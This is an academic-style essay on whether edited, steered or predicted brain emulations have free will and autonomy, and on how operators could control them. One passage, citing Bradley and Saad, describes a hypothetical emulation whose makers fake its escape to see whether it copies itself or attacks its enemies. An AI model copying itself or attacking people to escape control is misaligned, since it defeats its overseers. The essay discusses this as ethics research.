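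Mele thinks that losing one's values differs from starting with values one didn't choose, even if one did very little to form the values one lost. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just becoming responsible for what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with a young rascal's, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mickey deserves little credit for having been kind, but blaming him now seems unfair. He had learned a little from the results of his own behaviour, and he would hardly have been unkind if the manipulators had left him alone.

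*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues, by contrast, that the way people get their values has little to do with whether they are responsible. It grants that manipulators wrong their victims and that stories about manipulation raise puzzles about identity.

The victim's ability to judge the change may be relevant. The murderous Beth notices that her desire is new and could wonder where it came from, but she has only Chuck's values left to judge it by. Because its edit was small, the edited copy still has nearly all of Ana's values and is better able to object. If it learned what the operator had done, it could decide that the dread had been a nuisance, or that it had been a useful warning worth taking seriously even without feeling it.

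Most people can't trace their own attitudes in this way, as Cyr points out, so freedom can't require that we know where all our values came from. John Christman proposed a weaker requirement in 1991. A desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be reasonably rational and not deceiving herself, and nothing must be stopping her from reflecting. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) lists Christman, Mele, and Fischer and Ravizza among the philosophers who think that some kinds of manipulation in a person's past take away autonomy.

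The edited copy shows how hard this is to apply. Ana would probably have resisted the operator's plan if he had explained it to her, but if he explains it to the copy afterwards, it may well say that it is glad to be rid of the dread. Relying on the copy's answer is too lenient, because the operator could add another edit that makes it grateful for all the others. But relying on Ana's can be too strict, since people who have got over a fear are often glad of changes they once resisted.

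### Does a copy started this morning have Ana's past?

A faithful copy that wakes up at nine o'clock remembers a childhood, a lease and years of inspecting bridges. On any account that makes an agent's past relevant, it matters whether those years count as the copy's own. This question makes little difference to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, which concerns values an agent can't shed, but the answer could determine whether an edit counts as manipulating the copy or creating it.

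In a close parallel, Mele imagines people who grow human bodies for years without letting them become conscious, then give each body a copy of somebody's psychology, including apparent memories. He calls these beings minutelings because they live for a minute at most. One minuteling wakes up with the psychology of a normal adult and faces the same moral decision as that adult, at the same moment and in an exactly similar situation. Mele doesn't know whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision. He believes that it and the adult are two different people, but he takes seriously the suggestion that they are one person in two places.

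If the copy is Ana, then it has been making decisions for most of forty years. It is as responsible for its values as she is, and it has all the evidence about itself that Fischer and Ravizza could require. An operator who edits it is manipulating Ana, so Mele's conditions excuse it for passing the unsafe bridges. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) describes a leading view of identity that might support the claim that the copy is Ana. On that view, a person continues to exist as long as her psychological characteristics continue through the right kind of cause, and a scan might be the right kind. Others hold that the material the mind runs on has to continue, in which case the copy can't be Ana.

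Another problem for the psychological view is that Ana is still at home. By Friday she and the copy have had different experiences and know different things. If each of them is Ana, they should be the same person, but if she breaks her leg, the copy can still walk around its simulated office. The view also implies, strangely, that if Ana stole £500 last year, two people now deserve punishment for a theft that only one person committed.

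Another answer is that the copy is a new agent without a past, like the "instant agents" that philosophers discuss. This makes no difference on Frankfurt's account or List's, since both depend only on what the copy is like now. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the copy might not be responsible for anything at nine o'clock, because all its evidence about itself came from Ana's actions. Mele considers a much weaker requirement, that an agent must have acted at least once before, which the copy would meet by turning the first page of the contract.

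Mele's own conditions don't excuse a new agent, because it has no earlier values for anyone to change. This supports holding a faithful copy responsible for its actions, but it has an odd consequence for edited copies. Suppose an operator starts a faithful copy and later edits it so that it will approve unsafe bridges. Under Mele's conditions, the edited copy has an excuse if it ran for twenty years before the edit, but not if it ran for only a minute, assuming a minute is too short to count as years of having values. If the operator edits the file before starting it, the resulting mind never has the excuse, however long he waits. An operator could therefore avoid the charge of manipulation by shutting a copy down and starting an edited one in its place. Frankfurt could accept this result, because he doesn't think manipulation excuses people, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks an agent's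 past matters.

The copy's connection with Ana may also matter. Donald Davidson described a being called Swampman, who comes into existence fully formed, and argued that he would have no thoughts because he lacks the right causal history. Mele points out that a minuteling doesn't have this problem, since it gets its psychology from a real person by a suitable causal route. The same is true of the copy. Its thoughts about the flat are about the particular flat where Ana once lived, because her memories caused the copy's.

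Perhaps the copy isn't Ana, but its values descend from hers in the right way. The copy would then be like an inspector who takes over a bridge from a colleague and inherits the colleague's notebook. She can rely on twenty years of measurements she didn't take, because someone took them carefully and nobody has tampered with them since. She can't claim credit for the work of taking them. But if someone changed a figure before she got the notebook, she has as much reason to complain as if he had changed it afterward.

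The copy can likewise rely on values that Ana tested over many years. It is mistaken if it thinks it signed the lease, but the lease did go badly, and the lesson is as good for the copy as for her. If an operator changes those values without permission, it doesn't matter whether he does it just before or just after starting the copy. Mele's conditions give this result only if we extend them to cover the values that an agent's own values descend from. With that change, the copy that passes unsafe bridges is excused.

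Credit for forming a character doesn't pass to the copy so easily. If Ana spent ten years learning to control her temper, she deserves some praise for being patient, while her copy has only benefited from her effort. On Cyr's view, the copy might at first be a little less responsible than Ana for what it does, because it didn't help form its character. But it can start questioning its values on the first morning, using all the skill Ana acquired at doing so. For an ordinary decision like turning down a contract, the difference in responsibility is probably small.

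This answer avoids most of the trouble with the other two. It doesn't require us to say that one person is in two places, or that a minute's difference in timing decides whether an operator has manipulated a mind or created one. We still have to decide how much an operator can change before the result is a new mind. Mele notes that some readers of his stories worry that the brainwashers have replaced Beth with another person. Likewise, an operator who changed nearly everything about a scan of Ana would have made something close to a designed mind, and it would be odd to treat Ana's past as that mind's inheritance. Changing only a dread of long contracts would not be nearly enough to have that result.

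### Changes that fit the character

People change, so an emulation that could never change would be worse off than Ana. Sekatskaya offers a test for when a digital agent changes its character freely. The change must be coherent with what she calls the agent's personality frame, which includes its basic ways of reasoning, its stable preferences and its higher-order goals. The agent's own goals must also guide the change, without programmers overriding them. If other people rewrite an agent without its consent, she counts that as manipulation.

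Coherence alone would be a poor safeguard. Reducing the dread fits the rest of Ana's character quite well, since she is proud of her work and might have got over the lease in time. An operator who knows a character thoroughly can often find a change that fits it and also suits him. He can also make a series of small changes, each of which fits the character produced by the one before, and after a hundred of them the copy may be somebody Ana would dislike.

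Sekatskaya could compare every change with the person's original character instead of the latest one, but this test has trouble with the soldier's son who became a mercenary and then a peace activist. He gave up almost everything he believed. If his change fits his original character, it is hard to see what change wouldn't. If it doesn't fit, the test counts him as unfree because he thought hard about his life.

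So compatibilists have to rely mainly on the requirement that a change come from within. The edit to Ana's copy fails this requirement because the operator made it without asking anyone, so the copy's character didn't change freely. But the copy might still act freely on its new attitude, especially ten years later, after it has had reason to regret a few contracts of its own.

It is also hard to say what counts as coming from within when somebody else controls what a mind experiences. Suppose a faithful copy thinks about its dread for a month and then asks the operator to reduce it. He carries out the edit, but the decision is the copy's, and the change seems acceptable. Now suppose that during that month he let the copy meet only people who were happy in long-term jobs. The copy makes the same request, for reasons that it finds convincing and that fit its character. The operator has still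 got the inspector he wanted, without editing the copy's mind until it asked him to.

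## Whether running on a computer takes freedom away

Suppose an operator starts a faithful copy of Ana, gives it the contract, and waits until Friday for its answer without interfering, for example by choosing everyone it meets. The copy still runs on a computer, and some people think that is enough to make it unfree. They give different reasons: that computers are deterministic, that programs serve purposes set by somebody else, that anyone with the file can copy and predict the mind, or that a simulated brain doesn't really cause anything.

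### The same file gives the same answer

A computer's program and current state normally determine its next state. An emulation may also need some randomness, because real neurons are noisy. Programmers usually supply this with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same series. So if the operator saves Ana's copy on Monday and runs it twice with the same seed and the same sights and sounds, the copy will hesitate at the same moments both times and decline in the same words on Friday.

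Large computers aren't always this repeatable in practice. Processors working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a brain model might magnify the difference. But engineers can prevent this with some effort, and it would be odd if the copy's freedom depended on whether they did so.

Compatibilists don't think determinism in itself threatens free will, whether in a brain or a computer. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, describe a deterministic robot that they think can rightly believe it has free will. At each tick of a clock, the robot's many specialised processors compete to broadcast a short message to all the others. They count these broadcasts as conscious thoughts. When the robot plays chess, it broadcasts that it has a choice of moves, its processors suggest moves and consequences,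 and it chooses the move it rates best. A seeded pseudorandom generator supplies any randomness it needs. While it is still calculating, the robot knows that it has options but doesn't know which one it will take.

"Rightly" is a surprising word here, because Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nobody has. The robot does have what they call the exercise of free will, which is choosing whichever option seems best. Many compatibilists would call that part of free will, and the faithful copy has it too. Blum and Blum make an exception for a robot whose decisions an outside operator controls, for instance through a special processor whose messages always win. The steered copy's operator instead makes sure that the dread always loses, which has much the same effect.

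### What a libertarian would need

Libertarians about free will think a copied mind isn't free if everything it will do is settled in advance. But Robert Kane, one of the best-known libertarians, doesn't require every free action to be undetermined. As Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues explain in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), he concentrates on hard choices in which someone has strong motives on both sides and must struggle to decide. The outcome of that struggle isn't settled in advance. These choices shape the person's character, and she can then be responsible for later actions that come from it.

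Ana's week with the contract could be a choice of this sort, but the copy's week couldn't be as long as a seed supplies the randomness. The copy might still be responsible for declining. If Ana formed her character through undetermined choices and the copy inherits her values, then its refusal comes from a freely formed character. But the copy couldn't add any free choices of its own, and over thirty years of deterministic decisions, its character would owe less and less to hers. The designed mind would not inherit a character formed by free choices.

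An engineer could fix this fairly cheaply by replacing the seed with a device that measures radioactive decay. Chips and brains are made of the same kinds of matter, and chips are predictable only because engineers work hard to keep noise out of them. To satisfy Kane, the noise would have to affect the copy's struggle over the contract, and a random flicker in the part of the model that handles vision probably wouldn't. Kane also needs noise to play the same part in human brains, and nobody has shown that it does. Tononi and colleagues think that quantum events are unlikely to influence a decision made over a few seconds. If they are right, and if the same holds over a week, Ana may be no better off than a copy with a seed.

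Suppose brains do have the right sort of noise, and the operator runs two copies from the same file, each with its own decay counter. By Friday one has declined and the other has signed. They started with the same character and reasons, so the difference between them seems to be luck. Kane replies that luck doesn't always excuse people. If a man brings his fist down on a glass table and whether it breaks is a matter of chance, he can't blame chance when it does, because he was trying to break it. Both copies wanted the money and both wanted to be able to leave, so each succeeded in something it was trying to do.

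This is a good reason to say that each copy acted, but it gives little reason to say that the noise gave them control. The man would be just as responsible for breaking the table if it had been certain to break.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying nuclei. He can't believe that the robot would lose its free will if somebody replaced the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation and changed nothing else. A libertarian can insist that it would, since an undetermined choice differs from a determined one even if nobody can tell them apart. But then an operator could give an emulated mind free will, or take it away, by switching its source of random numbers, while the mind went on thinking in the same way.

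Some libertarians would dismiss the decay counter. They believe that a person can start a new chain of events without anything causing her to do so, and a copy whose every step follows from a program plus some noise seems unable to do this. But if Ana herself changes what her neurons do, her brain should sometimes depart from even the best model of it. Researchers could look for such departures, and finding any would show that the copy wasn't faithful. If Ana's contributions always matched the model's odds, it would be hard to say what she was contributing.

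### Whose purpose a program serves

A more ambitious argument concludes that nobody could ever put a free mind into digital form, however good the scanner. It relies on two definitions. An algorithm is a procedure that follows rules to obtain a desired result in a finite number of steps. A free being is one that can set the aims of its own activity. The argument goes:

1. An algorithm exists to obtain a result that somebody wants, so its purpose comes from outside it. It can fail to achieve that purpose, but it can't question it.
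2. A free being sets its own purposes.
3. So no computer running an algorithm is free.
4. Computers store programs in the same form as other data, so a computer could treat any finite string of bits as a program.
5. So no finite string of bits can fully represent a free mind, and nobody can transfer a free mind digitally.

Some programs choose between goals. Defenders reply that such a program still uses a higher goal it was given to choose between them. Courtenage made a similar reply about machines that rewrite their own code.

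The argument depends mostly on its definition of freedom. Defenders contrast a free being with one whose behaviour depends entirely on the signals that reach it and on how its programs or neurons process them. By that standard, Ana is free only if her decisions involve something besides signals and neurons. The conclusion is only that nobody can digitise her if she is free in this sense, which leaves open whether she is. Someone who thinks Ana decides by means of her neurons will conclude that neither she nor the copy is free in this sense. A compatibilist will add that both may be free in another sense, which the argument doesn't cover.

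The word "purpose" also changes meaning between the first two steps. The emulation program's purpose is to compute what each model neuron does next, while the copy's purpose in declining the contract is to be able to leave. A telephone's purpose is to carry speech, but a customer can use it for their own purposes, such as cancelling the line. If Ana's copy gives up bridges, takes up painting and refuses to speak to the operator, the program is still working correctly as long as Ana would have done the same.

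The two kinds of purpose are more alike in the designed mind, but we still can't tell from the definition of an algorithm whether that mind could ever stop liking long commitments.

The last step also has a problem, because a description needn't share the properties of what it describes. Suppose a laboratory used a digital description of Ana's brain to grow a living brain just like hers. Defenders accept that, by their argument, this could not transfer a free mind, although they allow that a non-digital method of copying might. But the new brain would run on the same chemistry as Ana's. The fact that a computer could have run the description as a program is no evidence that the brain is following one.

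Defenders have a stronger argument when they worry about rounding. To digitise a signal, a machine measures it at intervals and rounds each measurement. If the signal has no frequencies above a certain limit, measuring often enough captures all of it, but the rounding always loses something. Listeners don't notice this in recorded music because human hearing isn't precise enough. Nobody has shown that a brain would tolerate similar rounding. So a digital copy of a brain might not be faithful, but this gives us no reason to call a faithful copy unfree.

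### A mind that others can copy and predict

People are already fairly predictable. Aaronson wrote a program that had users press G or H in any order they liked and tried to predict each key. It used only crude patterns in their earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. He doesn't think such results threaten anyone's freedom, but he is troubled by the thought of a machine that could predict every choice a person would ever make, or give the exact odds where physics leaves room for chance.

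Aaronson uses this machine to distinguish two kinds of compatibilism. Strong compatibilists say that a person could have free will even if the machine existed and she could check its predictions afterwards. Weak compatibilists say that she could have free will in a universe that runs entirely on impersonal laws, but not necessarily in one where somebody could build the machine. He accepts the weak kind and rejects the strong kind.

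The operator of a faithful copy can more or less predict what it will do by running the same file on a faster computer. The operator could seal the prediction on Monday and let the copy read it on Friday, after it has acted. If told the prediction in advance, the copy might deliberately do the opposite, but the operator doesn't have to tell it. The amount of calculation behind the copy's decisions doesn't prevent prediction either because, as Aaronson points out, a predictor needs only a little more computing power than the mind it is predicting.

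Whether anyone could do this to Ana depends on physics. A predictor would have to learn the state of her brain without wrecking it, and quantum mechanics limits what anyone can learn. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the odds of measuring 0 or 1. Two copies would have the joint state α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩. But quantum processes are linear, so a machine that could copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ would turn the qubit into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩ instead. The two results agree only if α or β is zero. Therefore no machine can copy every unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit doesn't help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

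Aaronson suggests that the brain might magnify tiny quantum details until they affect what someone decides. He doesn't think ordinary quantum randomness would make those decisions free, because it follows precise odds. He looks instead to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can reliably put odds on the outcome, as with whether humans will meet aliens in the next 500 years. He thinks this uncertainty could come from microscopic details of how the universe began, which no later observer could learn without disturbing them. He is sceptical of this picture, and defends it only as a sensible idea that science could show to be false.

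If the picture is right, Ana has a kind of unpredictability that her digital copy lacks, and no scanner could produce a copy sure to match her in every close decision. But this unpredictability doesn't obviously make her freer, because a photon left over from the early universe is no more her doing than a dice roll. Aaronson says only that free will requires unpredictability. He leaves the question of whether a choice is really "willed by you" outside science, but we need to answer it before we blame anyone.

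He requires unpredictability because, if outsiders could completely predict a system, we might as well admit that we knew what made it tick. But a full account of what makes Ana tick would include her dread of being tied down and the week she spent weighing it against the money. That account would explain her decision without showing that someone else had made it.

List gives less weight to physical unpredictability. He thinks a person's options belong to the level at which we describe her beliefs and choices. As Tononi and colleagues summarise his view, many arrangements of neurons can amount to the same state of mind, such as wondering which charity to support, and some may lead to one choice and some to another. So the state of mind leaves the choice open even if each arrangement settles it. Tononi and colleagues object that this openness is only people's ignorance of what they will do.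 List would presumably reply that the options are real at the level of minds, no matter who knows about the neurons. If that reply works for Ana, it also works for the copy, even though the copy's operator can read every model neuron. However, neither Ana nor the copy has the kind of options Kane wants.

### Predicting someone by running them

The operator made the prediction in his envelope by running another copy, which remembered the lease, worried about the penalty and declined. Aaronson himself thinks nobody could find a practical difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of that person.

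Aaronson applies this idea to Newcomb's paradox. A predictor that has never been wrong offers you two boxes. The first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both seems bound to leave you $1,000 better off, yet everyone who takes only the second box ends up richer. Aaronson would take only the second box. He argues that to be so reliable, the predictor must have run a simulation detailed enough to be another you. For all you know, you are the one in the simulation, and your choice decides what goes into the second box.

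Ana's copy could read the contract without being able to tell whether its signature will count or the operator is only making a forecast. Any forecast would come from a decision the copy makes.

Krumm and Müller (2021) use a similar idea to defend free will in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They imagine John, a cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his whole flat, including his brain, and locked a computer in a safe to calculate what he would make. Other writers, such as the physicist Seth Lloyd, have stressed how long such a calculation might take. Lloyd argued that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. Krumm and Müller think speed is irrelevant, because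 if a correct answer that was ready before breakfast should worry John, one that was ready at lunchtime should worry him just as much.

They ask instead whether the computer had to go through something like John's memory of his wife to predict the omelette correctly. If it could have made the prediction in some unrelated way, he may be right to worry that his feelings had little to do with the omelette. But if every successful prediction has to reproduce those feelings, then they are the source of the omelette wherever the prediction is computed. John is then the source, as long as we identify him with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings rather than the particular matter in his kitchen.

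Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood, and they conjecture that it is common. They suspect that a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, can reproduce the results of most programs only by simulating them more or less step by step. The standard textbook designs work this way. But Krumm and Müller haven't proved that all universal machines must, and they found it hard even to state the conjecture precisely.

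If computational sourcehood is true, nobody could reliably foresee everything Ana's copy does without running something very like the copy. That would be a comforting answer to the envelope case, but there must be more to being the source of an action. Predicting the steered copy would also require reproducing its thoughts, along with the operator's damping, yet the steered copy didn't sign freely. Predicting a free action doesn't always require a detailed simulation either, since Ana can predict that an honest friend will return her purse without simulating a single neuron.

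A simpler reply is that predicting a choice doesn't control it. If the operator had thrown the envelope away, or had never made the forecast, the copy would have thought about the contract in the same way and given the same answer. The operator starts to affect what happens only when he uses what he has learned, for instance by repeating the week until he gets the answer he wants.

An emulation might also be hard to copy even though it runs on a computer. Aaronson describes research on quantum software that people could use but couldn't duplicate. If engineers could store part of an emulation in that form, someone who stole the machine couldn't copy the emulation. The engineers might still be able to, because someone who knows how to prepare a quantum state can prepare it again.

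### Whether a simulated brain causes anything

Giulio Tononi and his colleagues don't think prediction or determinism takes away free will. They say that if Ana has strong reasons to decline, she ought to make the same choice every time the same situation arises. Their objection to the copy comes from integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness.

According to this theory, a conscious thing exists for itself, not only for an observer. To do so, it must make a difference to itself as a single whole. Researchers can test a small system for this by working out what would happen if they cut the connections between its parts. If some cut would make no difference to the system's power over its own states, the system is not a single whole. Otherwise, the effect of the least damaging cut measures how unified the system is. This measure is called integrated information. Where several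 possible wholes overlap, only the one with the most integrated information exists for itself.

According to the theory, when Ana is awake, a large part of her cortex forms the most unified whole in her head, and that whole is her experience. Nothing that overlaps with this whole can also exist for itself, so her neurons, strictly speaking, don't exist alongside her. Tononi and colleagues also hold that only what exists for itself can properly cause anything. So when Ana weighs her reasons, decides and acts, she is the cause, not her neurons. This is their answer to the worry that people's brains, rather than the people themselves, determine what they do.

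An ordinary computer fails the test. Tononi and colleagues compare a system of four logic gates, the simple switches that make up a chip, with a small computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The computer does everything the four gates do, but the four gates form a single whole, while the computer divides into small unified pieces, such as its clock and its memory registers. Those pieces would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues say a bigger computer or a more complex simulation would make no difference. So on their view the faithful copy doesn't exist for itself, causes nothing and isn't responsible for anything.

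In the ordinary sense of "cause", the copy's states cause things. Its dread makes it decline to sign, and it signs if an operator removes the dread. Tononi and colleagues would also let us say, in this sense, that a rock rolling downhill caused the damage when it smashed an empty car. In their strict sense, though, the rock caused nothing, because it isn't conscious. So their claim that the copy causes nothing depends on their claim that it isn't conscious.

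This contradicts the assumption so far that the emulation is conscious and thinks. It also contradicts functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch as saying that a computer would not be conscious even if it ran a flawless simulation of a human brain.

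The evidence for the theory comes from brains. The cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, but people can lose it without losing consciousness. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum's neurons are connected in separate modules, through which signals mostly run one way. The theory also predicts that parts of the cortex affect one another less effectively in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and experiments have found that they do. But a functionalist can explain these results too, because a sleeping cortex does different things from a waking one.

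To decide between the two views, we would want systems that do the same things but have different internal connections. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three small systems of this kind, to which the theory assigns different amounts of consciousness. But a conscious brain and an unconscious copy of it would give the same answers to every question, including questions about what they felt. Tononi and colleagues would test the theory on human beings, who know their own experience directly, and then apply it to machines. That is reasonable, but our conclusion about the copy would then depend on how far we trust extending the theory to machines.

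Even if the theory is true, a silicon machine could be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be as conscious as we are if its physical parts affected one another much as neurons do. Tononi and colleagues likewise leave aside computers built to imitate the brain's wiring. Suppose an operator runs Ana's copy on such a machine, then moves the file to ordinary servers one night. The next morning, the servers output reports of having slept badly and still dreading the contract. On this theory, Ana's copy could make free decisions before the move, but afterwards no conscious person is there to make them. Some readers will take this as a reason to be careful about hardware, and others as a reason to doubt the theory.

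### What would be special to emulations

If freedom requires undetermined choices, a copy of Ana whose random numbers are all fixed by a seed is not free. Ana is not free either if chance doesn't play the right part in her brain. If it does, adding randomness from a radioactive decay counter at the right place in the copy might remove the difference between them, unless Ana starts new chains of events in a way that no random noise could imitate.

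The argument about purposes would separate all human beings from all digital minds only if people set their aims by some means beyond their neurons' processing of signals, and the argument does not show that they do.

Predictability would be a special problem for emulations if human decisions depend on physical details that nobody can copy and freedom requires the resulting unpredictability. Physicists and neuroscientists may one day settle whether such details matter in the brain, but not whether freedom requires them, and the case that it does looks weak. If the details don't matter, somebody could in principle predict Ana too, though predicting her copy would still be much easier.

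The difference between Ana and a copy of her on an ordinary computer would be sharpest under integrated information theory, where Ana would have free will and the copy would have none. But the copy would also have no experiences and no life of its own, so an operator who edited or steered it would not be taking anyone's freedom away. The same conclusion would apply to both the edited copy and the designed mind if they ran on the same computer, because the origin of a mind's character plays no part in the theory.

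## How others could control an emulated person

Suppose again that Ana's copy is conscious on an ordinary computer. Its mind is a set of files on a machine that belongs to someone else. Anders Sandberg writes in "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014), in a passage quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), that anyone with access to the machine can erase an emulation, change its mental states, or copy it without its noticing. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in a 2015 paper that Chomanski also quotes, compare the person who runs a simulated world to a god, because that person can adjust the minds in it, work apparent miracles, and change the past by going back to a saved version.

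An operator can use these powers as easily on a faithful copy as on a designed mind, because they don't depend on where the mind's character came from. He can use them to stop a copy from living by its own values, which is the first part of autonomy, or to subject it to his control, which violates the second. In some cases he can do so without affecting the copy's free will.

People already drug, indoctrinate, imprison and spy on each other. Much of what an operator could do to an emulated person differs only in being more thorough. An act differs in kind if it takes away something that even a badly treated human being keeps.

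### What an operator could do

Editing a copy's values damages the first part of autonomy. The nearest human equivalents, drugs and indoctrination, are imprecise and unreliable. A sedative might calm Ana's dread of commitment but would also make her sleepy, and a cult can spend years on a recruit and still lose him. An operator, however, can try an edit on a test copy, see what else it changes, and adjust it until it does only what he wants.

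*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When Emma has a thought that the company considers dangerous, its engineers induce stress or fear until she stops having it. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. This is horrible, but abusive families and cults do much the same without this technology. People can also lose their values through brain injuries, so the difference between emulated and biological people here is one of degree.

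An operator can edit a copy's memories without changing its values. If the operator deletes the memory of the lease, the copy may still dislike being tied down, but it has lost its best evidence that a long contract would make it miserable. It then reasons from its own values to a conclusion that Ana would know was wrong. A persistent liar can do something similar by convincing his wife that a quarrel never happened, but she may find a letter about it or ask a friend who was there.

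The copy can't count on the letter or the friend, because the operator can also falsify everything it sees and hears. Emma's makers often let her believe that she has escaped into the real world, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase the memory, alter her and test her again. This control differs in kind from that of censors and confidence tricksters, who also control what people learn but didn't make the world their victims live in. Their victims may run into a fact that they forgot to hide. When the copy tries to check something, the operator controls the result. If it rings a friend, he can fake the friend who answers.

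The copy may still have free will while it is being deceived. Suppose it takes a bribe to approve an unsafe bridge, not knowing that the bridge is simulated. It still chose to risk people's lives for money, and we could blame it for that. But it can't govern its life if its decisions don't affect the things they are about. If it quits engineering and spends ten years painting for admirers who don't exist, it has only imagined living by its own values.

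Pausing, slowing or deleting a copy damages the second part of autonomy, as imprisonment and killing do, without changing the copy's values or beliefs. A paused copy doesn't suffer during the pause as a prisoner would, but it also can't think, complain or plan an appeal. It may wake to find its friends ten years older. A long period under anaesthetic would have the same effect on Ana, so the difference is one of degree.

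Changing a copy's speed is a stranger kind of control, one that no jailer has over a prisoner. At a thousandth of normal speed, Ana's week of work on the contract would take about nineteen years, and the firm would have hired somebody else by then. At 1,440 times normal speed, the copy would wait a day for every minute that someone outside took to reply. Emma lives through about ten million years of one stage of her training in just under two years of ordinary time. In a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can deal with other people.

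If an operator deletes a copy and keeps no backup, he has killed it. If he keeps a backup, it is less clear whether anybody has died. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, the paper raises the question of killing one version while others keep running. Sandberg thinks the ordinary rules about killing carry over to emulations. BioEdge quotes him as saying that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to the equivalent emulation. He adds that this could leave us looking after large numbers of damaged emulations that nobody can cure.

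An operator who only wants obedience can threaten deletion without carrying it out. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2016 that most emulations would effectively be slaves, partly because copying would make threats work better. An employer could create a few dozen copies, tell them to excel or die, and see how well they did. He could then threaten all the other copies with terrible pain unless they matched that performance. Slave owners have always had to guess how much their slaves could do, because slaves could hide some of their ability, but this employer could find out by testing the first copies. Caplan isn't troubled by this because he doesn't think emulations would be conscious, but it should trouble anyone who thinks they would be.

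An operator might also read a copy's mental states. Reading a thought doesn't change it, but it puts the copy at a great disadvantage. In a pay negotiation, the operator would know the lowest offer the copy would accept before it named a figure, and he would find out about any plan to leave. Perfect mind-reading would remove even the privacy of unspoken opinions, which a person under constant police surveillance still has. Operators may never read minds that well, because a complete record of the activity of billions of model neurons doesn't explain what the activity means. But an operator who couldn't interpret the record could start a second copy, pretend to be its friend, and ask it about its thoughts.

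### Making a refusal disappear

Suppose an emulated copy of Ana declines a contract on Friday. The operator then loads the version of her he saved on Monday, and she reads the offer with no memory of having seen it.

Salesmen and interrogators also keep repeating a question, but the person they are wearing down remembers having said no. She can get angry, and she may find it easier to refuse the second time. The copy can't hold out against the operator this way, because as far as it knows he has never asked before, and this is another difference in kind. A drug that stopped Ana forming memories would come closest, but the week would still have passed for everyone she knows, and one of them could tell her.

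Employers would have reasons to restore copies even if none of them ever refused anything. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people work much better at some moments than at others. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when it was at its best, start a copy from that moment for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Emma's makers discover that she does many kinds of clerical work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so they restore her to that state each time they need those tasks done. Bradley and Saad cite the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) in connection with this example.

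Restoring a copy also stops its values from changing. Shulman suggests replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same file, so that none of them has long enough to develop different loyalties. This is a problem for the idea that a mind is free if it could come to question its values. Ana's copy could come to regret a ten-year contract after a few years under it. If the operator restores the copy every evening, it keeps the ability to change its mind but never has enough time to use it.

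Hanson is less worried. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that an employer who used only brief copies of one emulation would lose a lot of innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. Employers might therefore let some copies run for years. Hanson also thinks that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. For example, an emulation might accept that it will start with certain resources and stop running when it can no longer pay for itself.

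Before a copy exists, only the person it will be made from can agree to its terms. Suppose Ana agrees on Sunday that her copy will work on Monday and stop running that night. The copy wakes up remembering that it agreed and understanding why, unlike a child whose parents made a bargain on its behalf. But Ana keeps the fee and doesn't have to go through the ending she accepted, and by Monday afternoon the copy may have changed its mind. The agreement would be fairer if Ana made it without knowing whether she would be the one at home or the one on the computer. Even then, it might not bind the copy, because we don't usually hold people to a promise to die.

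### Consent obtained by search

An operator can also get a signature without editing, deceiving or threatening anyone. Suppose the firm doubles the length of the contract to twenty years, and each run of Ana now has only a 2 per cent chance of signing. If the runs are independent, the chance that a hundred of them all refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.13. So the chance of at least one signature is:

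1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With 228 runs, the chance that at least one signs rises to 99%. If each run had only one chance in a thousand of signing, about 4,600 runs would reach the same figure. Being very unlikely to agree protects Ana quite well, because a firm can't ask her thousands of times, but it hardly protects her copies if computing time is cheap.

The calculation is valid only if each run has its own random numbers and the 2 per cent describes how Ana's deliberation varies between runs. If the 2 per cent describes only the operator's uncertainty about her character, a hundred runs might easily produce a hundred refusals.

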